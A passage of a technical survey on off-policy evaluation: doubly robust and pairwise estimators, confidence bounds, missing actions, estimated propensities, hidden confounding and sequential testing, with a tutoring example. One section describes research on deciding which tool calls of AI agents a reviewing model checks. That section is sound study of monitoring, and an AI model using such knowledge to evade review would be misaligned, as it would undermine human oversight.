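A doubly robust estimate adds an importance-weighted average of the model's errors to the model's prediction. In the example with two exercises, the model predicts 0.4 for the policy that sets A and then B. A quarter of the logged students received that pair, each with a weight of 4, and the model's error for them is 0 − 0.4. The corrected estimate is 0.4 + ¼ × 4 × (−0.4) = 0. For the policy that sets two B's, it is 0.2 + ¼ × 4 × 0.4 = 0.6. Both estimates are right on average, although the model's predictions are wrong.

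Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method from one-step problems to trajectories. Let Q̂ be the model's prediction of the total future reward after a given history and action, and let V̂ be the average of Q̂ over the actions the candidate might take. Working backward from the end of the trajectory, where the estimate is 0, compute

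DRₜ = V̂(hₜ₋₁) + ρₜ × ( Rₜ + DRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(hₜ₋₁, Aₜ) )

where ρₜ is the one-step ratio of the candidate's probability to the behaviour policy's. The result at t = 1 is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's value if the behaviour policy's probabilities are known and the model comes from separate data. Setting Q̂ to zero gives a form of importance sampling in which each reward counts only the ratios up to its own step.

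A good model has small errors, so multiplying them by large weights adds less noise. But Jiang and Li show that even a perfect Q̂ does not remove the variance from random rewards and transitions, which the weights still multiply. The estimate can therefore remain very noisy when trajectories are long and unpredictable.

Exact bounds are also harder to tighten for doubly robust estimates. Capping, smoothing and betting all require non-negative terms, but the model's errors can be negative, so a doubly robust estimate from one trajectory can be far below zero. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but with a range that includes the largest weight. Jiang and Li consider strict intervals too pessimistic in practice and use normal approximations instead. With these approximations, an agent using doubly robust estimates accepted good policies more readily than one using importance sampling, while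 being equally safe against bad ones.

Hanna and colleagues bootstrapped a variant that divides by the sum of the weights, as WIS does. Its estimate converges to the true value even if the model is wrong, so they recommend it when the model's quality is unknown. With few trajectories, however, the estimate is biased toward the value of the behaviour policy. This bias is harmless when the only question is whether a candidate beats the behaviour policy, but it can make the lower bound too high for a worse candidate. If strict guarantees are needed and the log is large enough, they recommend exact bounds on IS estimates.

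### Adding synthetic trajectories

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar correction to add synthetic trajectories to a log. Its main method, DR-PPI, fits a generative model to half of the log and uses it to simulate the candidate. It then uses the other half to correct the average simulated return, by comparing each real weighted return with simulated returns from the same starting point. It repeats this with the halves swapped, averages the two results, and puts a normal-approximation interval around the average. Again, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the log grows.

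They tested it on simulations of inventory control, sepsis treatment and a running robot (HalfCheetah), and on hospital records of potassium treatment (MIMIC-IV). The table gives the lengths of the nominal 95% intervals.

| Domain | IS, normal | IS, bootstrap | Real and synthetic data pooled, normal | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 1,930 | 1,982 | 55 (misses the true value) | 1,918 |
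| Sepsis | 1.58 | 1.48 | 0.008 (misses) | 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 282 | 272 | 152 (misses) | 282 |
| MIMIC-IV | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.008 (misses) | 1.19 |

Pooling treats synthetic trajectories as if they were real, which gives very short intervals centered on the wrong value. The correction fixes this but loses most of the apparent gain in precision. DR-PPI's intervals were clearly shorter than importance sampling's only for sepsis, where the environment is random and the generative model was good. Even there, the estimates for two policies with intervals of this length would have to differ by about 1.19 for the intervals not to overlap.

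The DR-PPI intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of repeated runs. Each domain had 50 runs except HalfCheetah, which had 25. The 24 successes in HalfCheetah are compatible with a true coverage of only 80%. Coverage also depends on knowing the behaviour policy. In the inventory problem, that policy takes each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. When Mandyam and colleagues shifted ten of these probabilities by 0.02, coverage fell from 96% to 82%.

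They suggest using whichever interval is narrower, DR-PPI's or the bootstrap's. If each interval misses the true value 5% of the time, choosing the narrower one after seeing both could miss it up to 10% of the time. An interval may also be narrow because the log lacks the large weights.

Their second method, CP-Gen, estimates a candidate's value from a given starting state. Its theorem guarantees, with a set probability, that the difference in return between one real and one simulated trajectory falls within a band. This does not ensure that the average difference falls within the band. If 97% of pairs differ by 0 and 3% differ by 100, a band containing only 0 covers 97% of pairs, but the average difference is 3. CP-Gen's intervals contained the true value in 92% to 98% of runs, so this gap in the argument had little visible effect on coverage in these domains.

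### A benchmark of offline selection

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (August 2026) measured how often an estimate picks the best of several new policies, which none of the experiments above did. It covers one-step decisions about whom to treat on a limited budget. Each policy scores people by their predicted benefit from treatment and treats the highest-scoring fraction. The benchmark uses five datasets, two with known outcomes for every choice and three from randomised trials, and simulates logs in which no importance weight exceeds 50.

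The smaller test had three candidates: two learned scoring rules and a random one. The larger test had six or seven, depending on the dataset, so a random guess would be right about 15% of the time. The table shows how often each estimate picked the best candidate.

| Candidates | Log | Model alone | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A separate log for each candidate | 65.6% | 57.3% |
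| 3 | One log, similar to one candidate | 67.9% | 57.3% |
| 3 | One log, unrelated to the candidates | 66.1% | 60.5% |
| 6–7 | A separate log for each candidate | 35.8% | 31.3% |
| 6–7 | One log, similar to one candidate | 34.4% | 32.4% |
| 6–7 | One log, unrelated to the candidates | 33.8% | 32.2% |

The model's lead is uncertain because, with datasets as the unit of analysis, every confidence interval for the difference includes zero. On the two datasets with known outcomes, the model led by 26 to 31 percentage points with an unrelated log. Importance weighting did better on the randomised trials, but there the "best" policy was defined as the one with the highest importance-weighted estimate from the same people, so the method and the benchmark shared some random error. The results with known outcomes are therefore better evidence, though they come from only two datasets.

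On a synthetic dataset with nonlinear outcomes in the benchmark, replacing a flexible model with a crude one raised the median relative error of the model-only estimate from 0.036 to 0.099, while the doubly robust error rose only from 0.037 to 0.049. The error for importance weighting was 0.058. On the other two types of data in that test, the model-only estimate remained the best or nearly the best. When the behaviour policy's probabilities had to be estimated from the log, the share of settings in which importance weighting was off by more than 10% rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, while the doubly robust estimate hardly changed. The benchmark recommends doubly robust estimates when the quality of the model is in doubt.

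Every method in the benchmark had to pick a policy, and even the best result with three candidates was wrong about a third of the time. Staff who want an error level of 5% would have to require a margin between the policies' estimates and accept that the method will sometimes decline to pick one. The benchmark's intervals would not be reliable enough to set that margin, because the nominal 95% intervals around the model-only estimates contained the true value only 89% of the time.

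## Measuring the difference on the same trajectories

The margin staff should require between two estimates depends on how the estimates' errors are related. Staff score both candidates on the same log, so a log with unusually many fast learners tends to raise both estimates, and subtracting one from the other removes part of the error.

To see how much, write X1 = w1G and X2 = w2G for the weighted returns of one trajectory, so that D = X1 − X2. The deviation of D from its mean is the deviation of X1 minus the deviation of X2. Squaring this and averaging gives

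Var(D) = Var(X1) + Var(X2) − 2 Cov(X1, X2)

The covariance is the average product of the two weighted returns' deviations from their means. It is positive if the two returns tend to be high in the same trajectories, and the variance of their difference is then smaller than the sum of their variances.

Bounding each value separately loses this benefit. With a normal approximation, separate bounds support choosing π1 only if D̄ exceeds the sum of the two policies' margins, which is proportional to the sum of the two standard deviations. A direct bound on the difference has a margin proportional to the standard deviation of D, which is never larger than that sum. In the two-action example at T = 1, the standard deviations are 0.6 for π1, 0.4 for π2 and 0.2 for D. The direct margin is therefore a fifth as wide, and the same decision needs 1/25 as many trajectories.

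### A narrower range

Algorithm 2 averages the differences, but its margin does not benefit from the pairing, because ω is the sum of the two policies' largest weighted returns. If both candidates pick A with probability 0.6, every difference is zero, yet ω is 18,200 at T = 50.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any interval that is certain to contain D. Since D = (w1 − w2)G, the staff can compute the largest and smallest possible values of w1 − w2 from the policies. At T = 1, where the difference is either 0.4 or 0, the true range is 0.4, while ω is 2.4. The required number of trajectories is proportional to the square of the range, so it falls 36-fold, from about 730 to about 20.

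Part of this reduction depends on knowing that B earns nothing, which staff would rarely know before a comparison. If they know only that returns lie between 0 and 1, D could be as low as −0.4 after a B, so D's range is 0.8 and the reduction is ninefold.

| T | Standard ω | Range if returns can be anything from 0 to 1 | Range given the actual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
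| 2 | 2.88 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 4.98 | 4.32 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 12.38 | 12.17 | 6.59 |
| 50 | 18,201 | 18,201 | 9,262 |

For long trajectories, pairing hardly narrows the range. At T = 50, the last column is about half of ω only because the all-B trajectory, which has the largest weight under π2, has a return of zero. An analyst who bounded the two policies separately could use the same fact and would also get 9,262.

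### Why large weights stop coinciding

The variance shows the same pattern.

| T | Var(X1) + Var(X2) | Covariance | Var(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.39 | −0.06 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 3.62 | −0.21 | 4.03 |

At T = 1, the covariance removes 92% of the variance. From T = 6 onward it is negative, so the difference varies more than it would if each candidate had its own independent log of the same size. (Splitting the one log between the candidates would still be worse. At T = 10 it would raise the variance from 0.51 to 0.79.)

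This follows from the formula Cov(X1, X2) = E[w1w2G²] − V1V2. Each A multiplies w1 by 1.2 and w2 by 0.8, and each B does the reverse. The product w1w2 is therefore 0.96ᵀ for every trajectory, or 0.13 at T = 50, so a trajectory with a large weight under one candidate must have a small weight under the other. At T = 50, the all-A trajectory has a weight of 9,100 under π1 and 0.000014 under π2. As T grows, the first term shrinks to zero and the covariance approaches −V1V2, or −0.24.

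These candidates depart from the behaviour policy in opposite directions. If both depart in the same direction, their large weights fall on the same trajectories. Suppose that π2 picks A with probability 0.59 instead of 0.4. At T = 50, the two variances add up to 4.99, but the covariance is 2.41, so the variance of the difference is only 0.17. The gap is now 0.01, and a test based on the normal approximation needs about 13,500 trajectories, compared with about 390,000 if the two estimates were independent.

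The range falls much less for this pair, from 13,000 to about 5,200, because a trajectory of 50 A's still has very different weights under the two policies. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range, so the bound it gives reflects little of the benefit. Staff comparing similar policies over many steps need a bound that uses the observed spread of the differences.

### Pairwise estimators

Companies that recommend products or videos often face this comparison. They want to know whether a new policy beats the one in production, and they have data from a third policy that acts more randomly than either. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, propose estimating the difference directly for such one-step problems. Their basic estimate is

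Δ-IPS = (1/n) × Σᵢ (w1ᵢ − w2ᵢ) Gᵢ

This is the same number as D̄, but they calculate its standard error from the observed differences. They give a corresponding estimate based on WIS, with an approximate standard error, and a third version that subtracts a constant β, called a baseline, from every return:

Δβ-IPS = (1/n) × Σᵢ (w1ᵢ − w2ᵢ)(Gᵢ − β)

Both weights have expectation 1, so w1 − w2 has expectation 0 and any fixed β leaves the estimate unbiased. Setting the derivative of the variance with respect to β to zero gives the best choice:

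β* = E[ (w1 − w2)² G ] / E[ (w1 − w2)² ]

The same argument works for whole trajectories. In the two-action example, β* is 0.5 for every T. At T = 1, action A then contributes 0.4 × 0.5 and action B contributes −0.4 × (−0.5), so every trajectory gives exactly 0.2, the true gap. The baseline also helps where the covariance does not, reducing the variance of the difference from 0.51 to 0.10 at T = 10 and from 4.03 to 0.54 at T = 50.

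Jeunen and Ustimenko estimate β* from the log itself, which makes the terms depend on one another and rules out an exact bound. Staff who want the guarantee can fix β in advance at half the largest return. If returns lie between 0 and 1, each term then lies between −M/2 and M/2, where M is the largest value of |w1 − w2|. In the two-action example, this halves the range at T = 50 without any knowledge of the rewards, so Hoeffding's inequality needs a quarter as many trajectories.

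The betting rule cannot use these terms because some of them are negative, but it can use a different combination. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, add π1's weighted return to π2's weighted shortfall:

Z = w1G + w2(1 − G)

Z is never negative, and its mean is V1 + (1 − V2), or 1 plus the gap. The rule returns π1 if the lower bound on the mean of Z is above 1, and returns π2 if the same test succeeds with the policies swapped. Only one of these results can be an error, so each test can use the whole of δ. By a rough calculation for the two-action example, the rule needs about 40 trajectories at T = 10 and about 800 at T = 50 to return π1 half the time, compared with 400 and 2,800 for separate bounds. Z works best when the candidates differ substantially. If they are nearly identical, Z is nearly equal to the importance weight, which varies even though the differences are close to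 zero.

Jeunen and Ustimenko tested their estimates on simulated recommendations with 5, 10 or 15 possible actions and logs of 800 to 1.6 million records. They repeated each comparison 1,000 times. The pairwise estimates detected the difference between two trained policies more often than separate estimates did, and the version with a baseline did best.

In another simulation, each action was a list of five continuous numbers and the true gap was 0.005. Separate intervals overlapped in every setting, so they never detected the difference. If the three policies have equal spread, the standard deviation is roughly 0.01 for each difference and about 0.5 for a single weighted reward, so pairing clearly accounts for most of the improvement in this simulation. But requiring two separate intervals not to overlap is stricter than necessary even when the estimates are independent, so the comparison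 somewhat overstates the covariance's contribution.

They also trained two policies for a video platform with over 160 million monthly users, one by maximising a lower bound on the policy's value and the other by maximising a lower bound on its improvement over production. In two-week live tests, the first policy raised the target metric by 0.04% to 0.27% and the second by 0.14% to 0.32%. These intervals overlap, and the second test had more than twice as many users, so the results do not establish that the pairwise method produced a better policy.

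### Live trials of similar policies

An ordinary A/B test assigns users at random to one of two policies and compares the groups' average returns. If the policies are identical, the true gap is zero, but the averages still differ by chance because the groups contain different people. An importance-weighted estimate of the gap would be exactly zero because it evaluates both policies on the same trajectories.

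A log can therefore be more informative than a live trial. In the two-action example at T = 1, a trial that splits n trajectories equally between π1 and π2 estimates the gap with variance 0.96/n, while D̄ from a log of n trajectories has variance 0.04/n. The log remains more informative up to T = 4, but at T = 50 the trial is about 210 times as informative.

Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2025), in *Practical Improvements of A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, combine the two approaches. They run both policies but treat all the resulting data as one log from a mixture of them. With equal groups, they multiply each reward by

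2 × (P1 − P2) / (P1 + P2)

where P1 and P2 are the probabilities of the actions so far under the two policies. This factor always lies between −2 and 2, however long the trajectory, whereas weights based on a third policy's log can grow exponentially. It is zero if both policies were equally likely to take those actions, and close to 2 or −2 if only one of them would plausibly have done so. If the policies never take the same action, the estimate reduces to the ordinary difference in averages.

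In a simulated one-step problem with ten actions and rare rewards, the method cut the variance 19-fold for similar policies, 2.8-fold for moderately different ones and 1.1-fold for very different ones. When one group was four times the size of the other, the reduction for similar policies rose to 27-fold. Sakhi and colleagues also simulated users who grow bored with repeated recommendations, and found a large improvement for short sequences and a modest one for sequences of up to 32 steps. Small differences between policies accumulate over time. If one policy never takes an action that the other takes 1% of the time, the other has less than a 1% chance of avoiding that action for 500 steps.

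The method does not always reduce the variance. Its optimality proof shows that it minimises a substitute for the variance, based on the average squared size of each weighted reward. If every user earns a reward of 1 whatever happens, the ordinary difference in averages is exactly zero, but the weighted estimate still varies with the mix of actions in the data. Subtracting a baseline would fix the problem in this example. The problem is hard to see when rewards are rare, as in the one-step simulation.

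*Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods* (Jeunen, 2026), a later paper, shows that the ordinary A/B test already contains such a baseline. It treats assignment to a group as the action. If a user joins the first group with probability p, the difference between the two weights is 1/p for that group and −1/(1 − p) for the other. The best baseline is (1 − p) times the first group's average plus p times the second's. Substituting these into Δβ-IPS gives exactly the ordinary difference in averages. The published derivation of its variance contains two errors that cancel, so the result is correct. It sets the mean of the weighted terms to zero when it should equal the gap, and it omits a term.

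Jeunen concludes that the variance calculation for standard errors should divide by n − 2 instead of n − 1, because the baseline comes from the same data. This raises the variance by 5.6% with 20 users and by 0.1% with 1,000.

The equivalence extends to methods that subtract a prediction for each user, such as one based on the user's behaviour before the experiment. For one-step problems, Jeunen writes the pairwise doubly robust estimate as

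(1/n) × Σᵢ [ (w1ᵢ − w2ᵢ)(Gᵢ − f(xᵢ, aᵢ)) + Σₐ (π1(a | xᵢ) − π2(a | xᵢ)) f(xᵢ, a) ]

where x is the information available before the action and f is the predicted return. If f ignores the action, the second part is zero, because the probabilities of each policy add up to 1. What remains is Δβ-IPS with a separate baseline for each user. The tutor's staff could use it with whole trajectories by predicting each student's learning gain from the pre-test and subtracting the prediction from the actual gain. The prediction can be poor without biasing the comparison, provided that it comes from separate data.

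Treating the group as the action ignores any overlap between the policies' own actions. Jeunen leaves exploiting that overlap to future work, although Sakhi and colleagues had already done so.

### Differences without importance weights

Even when the candidates are similar, the variance of a weighted difference can grow exponentially with the number of steps, because each weight is still a product of ratios. A model avoids the product. Narang and colleagues measure the difficulty of learning the rewards at a given step by

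Σ (d1 − d2)² / dₑ

where d1, d2 and dₑ are the probabilities that the two candidates and the data-collecting policy reach a given state and take a given action there. States where the candidates behave alike and arrive equally often contribute nothing. In the example where the candidates differ only in two rarely visited states, the best data-collecting policy brings this quantity down to at most 15ε², or 0.0015 for ε = 0.01. The corresponding quantity for estimating a single policy's value is at least 1.

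*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fitted model to put a confidence interval directly around the difference between two policies in one-step problems. The method runs both policies in the same simulator and calculates how errors in the simulator's parameters would change the difference. If the policies pick action A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, overestimating A's average reward by 0.05 raises their estimated values by 0.03 and 0.02, but the estimated difference by only 0.01. The interval is valid only in the limit of a large log. The proof also requires the estimated difference to have some variance, which excludes identical policies.

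*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, November 2026) applies paired differences to AI agents that complete tasks through many tool calls. The aim is to decide which calls another model should review before they run. In one experiment, a customer-service agent looked up accounts and changed orders, and each proposed call went to review at random with probability one half. The candidate policies are rules such as "review every order cancellation" and "never review".

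Importance weights would soon fail here. Each decision multiplies the weight by 2 if the random draw matched the rule and by 0 otherwise, so only about one trajectory in 1,000 would match a rule for ten decisions. Sawarni and colleagues instead fit a model of b, the effect of one review given the history so far, assuming that later reviews follow the candidate rule. They estimate the rule's value by correcting each observed outcome Y:

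V̂ = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ Yᵢ + Σₜ (πᵢₜ − Aᵢₜ) × bᵢₜ ]

Here π is 1 if the rule calls for a review and A is 1 if a review took place. The correction adds the effects of reviews that the rule calls for but that did not take place, and removes the effects of reviews that took place but that the rule does not call for.

To compare a rule with never reviewing, they calculate how much each trajectory contributes to the error of each value estimate, including errors in the fitted effects. They subtract one contribution from the other within each trajectory, then calculate the variance of these differences across trajectories. This accounts for the covariance between the two estimates without estimating it separately. A related experiment on coding agents includes a rule that gives misleading feedback only if such feedback has already been given. The rule never starts, so it is identical in practice to never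 intervening, and its gain over never intervening is exactly zero.

For the customer-service agent, Sawarni and colleagues used 2,280 randomised trajectories to estimate the gains of nine review rules, then ran each rule directly in 456 new episodes. Both methods gave positive gains for all nine rules, and the direct estimate fell within the model's 95% interval for eight of them. This is encouraging, but the direct estimates are uncertain by up to about 6.5 percentage points either way. The intervals also depend on the effect model having the right form and are not adjusted for testing many rules, so picking the rule with the largest estimated gain would not keep the chance of error below a set δ.

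## Conditions the guarantee depends on

The safe rule keeps its chance of error below δ only under certain conditions. The behaviour policy must have some chance of taking any action the candidates might take. The staff must know its action probabilities, and nothing unrecorded may have influenced its choices. The staff must also fix the candidates and the size of the log before they look at any returns. The trajectories must be independent, and conditions after the choice must resemble those during logging. When one of these requirements fails, a larger log often makes a wrong choice more likely, because the margin shrinks while the estimated gap between the candidates remains biased.

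### Actions missing from the log

Suppose a tutor assigned each student a quiz or a reading, with equal probability, and never a video. 60% of students pass after a quiz, and 90% would pass after a video. Policy π1 picks a quiz or a video with equal probability, and π2 always picks a quiz, so V1 = 0.75 and V2 = 0.6. Because the log contains no videos, π1's IS estimate converges to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With enough data, Algorithm 2 returns π2, the worse policy, from almost every log.

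As Thomas and colleagues note, importance sampling underestimates a candidate in this situation. Trajectories that the log cannot contain count as zero, which is the worst possible return if returns are never negative. If the staff instead scored a pass as 0 and a failure as −1, zero would be the best return. The estimates would then converge to −0.2 for π1 and −0.4 for π2, and the rule would choose π1. Adding a constant to every return normally leaves the gap between the two policies unchanged, but here it changes the estimated gap, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

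The bounds that use both returns and reflected returns avoid this problem. In a large log, they put the value of π1 between 0.3 and 0.8 and the value of π2 close to 0.6, so the rule does not choose either policy.

Alif and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark built from intensive-care records. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-treatment combinations occurred more than 20 times in the records, so the benchmark relies on an assumption for the rest. By default, it assumes that a rare treatment works like the average of the common treatments in the same state. Under an alternative setting, a rare treatment leads immediately to death. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78.0% under the default and 0.8% under the alternative. For the clinicians' policy, the rates are 78.2% and 41.6%.

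Alif and colleagues prove that the second setting gives the lowest survival rate consistent with the data on common treatments. The highest possible rate is this minimum plus the probability that the policy ever uses a rare treatment. These intervals are often wide, so the method ranked only 6.6% of the pairs involving rare treatments. In a separate set of 19 policies, the method could not certify any as better than the clinicians' policy, whose survival rate could be as high as 89.2%. The best policy restricted to common treatments reaches 87.5%.

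None of the 152,237 comparisons certified on a simulator were wrong, but 110,330 of them follow from the theorem and could not have been wrong. The other 41,907 are the informative test because they also depend on the assumption that rare treatments have no hidden benefit. All of them were right, but rare treatments in that simulator are mostly harmful. In a second set of simulated problems, where rare treatments had a hidden benefit, 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that relied on the assumption were wrong.

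These tests also used the exact effects of the common treatments. When Alif and colleagues estimated those effects from 2,000 or 10,000 simulated hospital stays, 10.6% of the certified comparisons on the sepsis simulator were wrong. Most of the wrong comparisons were between two policies that never used a rare treatment, so sampling error caused them. Widening the intervals by resampling cut the error rate to 2.4% but certified only about half of all pairs. Exact 95% confidence sets certified no pairs. Staff therefore need a margin for sampling error as well as an interval for missing actions.

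The lasting remedy is to give every plausible action some probability in the next log. In the video example, if the tutor had assigned videos 5% of the time and split the rest equally, Algorithm 2 would need about 12,000 students to have a 50% chance of returning π1. At 20%, it would need about 2,000. Douglas and colleagues point out that designing a log in advance is difficult because an organisation may not know which policies it will later want to compare, and because the people in the log are real users who should be served well while the data is collected.

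### Estimated action probabilities

Many logs record the tutor's actions but not the probabilities with which it chose them. The staff then have to estimate the behaviour policy, and any error in the estimated probabilities is multiplied into the weight at every step. In the two-action example, suppose they estimate that the behaviour policy picks A with probability 0.55, when the true probability is 0.5. At T = 50, the IS estimates converge to 0.33 for π1 and 1.57 for π2, although the true values are 0.6 and 0.4 and no return exceeds 1. These limits rank the two policies in the wrong order for every T from 12 upward.

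Overstating the probability of A makes each A count for too little and each B for too much, which biases the comparison toward the candidate that chooses B more often. Understating it by the same amount exaggerates the true gap, giving estimates of 2.88 and 0.27.

*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) gives a general limit for non-negative returns. If every estimated probability is within a fraction r of the true one, the bias is at most

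V × [ (1/(1 − r))ᵀ − 1 ]

For r = 0.05 and T = 50, this is 12 times the true value. The paper also constructs a problem in which the bias does grow exponentially with T. In its experiment, an agent with five possible actions moved around a map for 15 steps, and an average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could make the estimated value wrong by more than 50%.

Estimated probabilities can also improve accuracy. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that estimating the behaviour policy from the same log often gave a smaller error than using its true probabilities. The two-action example at T = 1 shows why. In a log of ten trajectories with six A's, the true probabilities give IS estimates of 0.72 and 0.48, because the log contains more A's than expected. If the staff use the observed share of A's, 0.6, as the behaviour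 policy's probability of choosing A, the estimates are exactly 0.6 and 0.4.

Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain this result in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*. In one-step problems, the estimate with observed shares equals a doubly robust estimate whose model predicts the average reward observed after each action. For whole trajectories, they prove that letting the estimated probabilities depend on more of the history lowers the variance in large logs, even if the true behaviour policy ignores that history. It also increases bias in small logs. For example, a log with no A gives both candidates an estimate of zero.

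The safe rule cannot benefit from this gain in accuracy, because each weight now depends on every action in the log. The differences are therefore no longer independent, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Estimating the probabilities from separate data restores independence but leaves the estimate biased, and Hanna, Niekum and Stone found that it is less accurate than using the same data.

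Staff who can justify a limit r on the relative error of the estimated probabilities can still keep a guarantee. Every estimated weight is at most 1/(1 − r)ᵀ times the true one, so multiplying each lower bound by (1 − r)ᵀ makes it valid again, for both returns and reflected returns. In the two-action example with r = 0.01, the corrected bounds can still separate the policies at T = 10 if the log is large enough. Beyond 18 steps they cannot, however large the log, even if the estimated probabilities are exactly right. It is much better for the tutor to store each action's probability when it takes the action.

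### Hidden reasons for the logged actions

Suppose teachers, not software, decide who gets a hint. The teachers can see that half the students are struggling, but the log does not record this. Struggling students pass 60% of the time with a hint and 50% without one, while the others pass 95% of the time with a hint and 90% without one. Teachers give hints to two thirds of the struggling students and one third of the others, so half of all students get one.

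Hints help both groups. Always giving a hint has a value of 0.775, and never giving one has a value of 0.70. But in the log, only 71.7% of students with a hint pass, compared with 76.7% of those without, because struggling students received most of the hints. The IS estimates converge to these two pass rates, and with 100,000 students Algorithm 2 returns the worse policy from practically every log. The estimates are biased against whichever action went mainly to people who would have done badly anyway. If teachers had given most of the hints to stronger students, hints would look better than they are.

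If the teachers had recorded who was struggling, the staff could use two thirds and one third as the behaviour policy's probabilities and recover the true values. This works even if the new tutor will not know who is struggling. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) studies this case, in which the logs include the factors behind the logged actions but the policy in use has no access to them. It also proposes a test of how much value the policy loses without them.

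If nobody recorded the hidden factor, the staff can only ask how strong it would have to be to change their choice. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) puts a limit, Γ, on its influence. For two students with identical records, the hidden factor can multiply the odds of one action over another by at most Γ. The teachers' odds of giving a hint are 2 to 1 for struggling students and 1 to 2 for the others, so Γ is 4. The method computes the worst value a policy could have for each Γ, which shows the staff how large Γ must be before the preferred policy might stop being better.

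Even weak hidden influences compound over many decisions. If a hidden factor moves the probability of each action from 0.5 to 0.55 or 0.45, Γ is only about 1.5. But a trajectory in which the factor favoured all 50 logged actions is 117 times as likely as the recorded probabilities imply, so its weight is too large by the same factor. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that if hidden factors can affect every decision, the estimate is almost always open to question.

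Their bounds are more useful if unrecorded factors affect only one decision. In a simulated sepsis example, they compare two automated policies that differ only in whether they prescribe antibiotics on arrival. An emergency physician told them that this first decision often depends on unrecorded conditions, such as undiagnosed heart failure, and they assume that later treatment follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the bounds in their demonstrations could certify the better policy for Γ above 5 when one decision was affected, but became uninformative near Γ = 1.5 when all decisions were.

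An analyst cannot confirm a value of Γ from any log, and more data of the same kind will not narrow the range. Bounds for rare actions do not help either. When Alif and colleagues removed diabetes from the simulator's patient records, the share of wrong certified comparisons rose from 7.5% to 43.7%. When the range is wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends collecting additional data that resolves the hidden influence.

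Software can also have this problem. Namkoong and colleagues observe that automated systems at technology companies, too, use information that nobody logs. Storing the probability of each action solves it, because the weights are correct if they use the probability with which the system actually chose the action, whatever information went into it.

### Candidates built from the same log

The proof of the safe rule assumes that the candidates were fixed before the log existed. If a policy is learned from the log instead, its estimate can be far too high. Suppose the tutor gave hints to half of 1,000 students at random, half of all students passed, and no two students have the same profile. A learning algorithm could memorise the log and produce a policy that, for each logged profile, repeats the logged action if the student passed and takes the other action if the student failed. Each student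 who passed then has a weight of 2 and each who failed has a weight of 0, so the IS estimate is 1. If hints have no effect, a policy that always gives hints would get about 0.5. The difference is far above the margin of 0.172, even though the memorised choices are useless for new students.

Choosing among a few candidates causes a milder form of the same problem. If the staff test two policies on the whole log and accept one that passes, a mistake in either test can lead them to accept the wrong policy, so the chance of error can reach 2δ. Searching over many policies can raise it much further.

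Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the trajectories to find one candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it once. The staff can split their log the same way when they choose between two new policies, as long as neither policy depends on the test data. Testing on four fifths of the log instead of all of it widens Hoeffding's margin by only 12%.

The test data are no longer independent of a candidate policy if they influenced how it was chosen. Thomas and colleagues describe two versions of the procedure that runs each accepted policy to collect more data. The first discards the old test data after accepting a policy. The second keeps them, although they helped decide which policy ran next and therefore what data the next search used. Thomas and colleagues preferred the second version because it has more data for each test, and argued that the resulting bias is small compared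 with how conservative the exact bound is. Their argument is plausible, but in that version the guarantee strictly holds only until the first change of policy. In either version, δ applies to each round, so over k rounds the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can reach kδ.

### More than two candidates

To choose among k policies, Doroudi and colleagues compare them in pairs on the same log and return a policy only if it beats all the others. They count at most 2k − 3 comparisons and divide the allowed error by that number. (The printed algorithm divides by 2k + 3, which is more cautious.) Their argument has a gap. Earlier results determine which pairs the procedure compares, so the allowed error would have to cover every pair it might have compared.

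A simpler argument avoids the gap and gives a smaller correction for the safe rule. The procedure can return a worse policy only if that policy beats the best one. Whatever the order of the comparisons, only k − 1 policies could do this, so allowing each a δ/(k − 1) chance of wrongly beating the best policy is enough. The logarithm in the margin becomes ln((k − 1)/δ). For ten candidates at δ = 0.05, the margin is 32% wider than for two.

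If one policy must beat all the others, a near-tie at the top leads to a refusal, even if the other eight candidates are clearly worse. The staff may then prefer a procedure that eliminates the clearly worse policies and keeps the rest.

### Testing while the log grows

The margin β limits the chance of an error only when the staff run the rule once, at a log size chosen in advance. A tutor in daily use keeps adding to its log, so the staff will be tempted to run the rule every week until it returns a policy. The guarantee does not cover this, because each further check is another chance for random variation to exceed the margin. For example, if two policies are identical and the staff run a t-test at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points as the log grows, they will find a significant difference at least once about 19% of the time.

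Hoeffding's margin is wider, about three standard errors in the hint problem, so its error rate grows much more slowly. But the estimated gap between two tied policies eventually exceeds any margin proportional to 1/√n, by the law of the iterated logarithm. Staff who keep going until they get an answer will therefore pick the worse of two nearly tied policies almost half the time.

If the staff plan ten checks, they can use δ/10 for each, which widens the shorter version of the margin by 33%. With a confidence sequence, they can instead check after every trajectory and stop whenever they like. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each log size, that with probability at least 1 − δ all contain the true value. The betting bound described earlier has this property.

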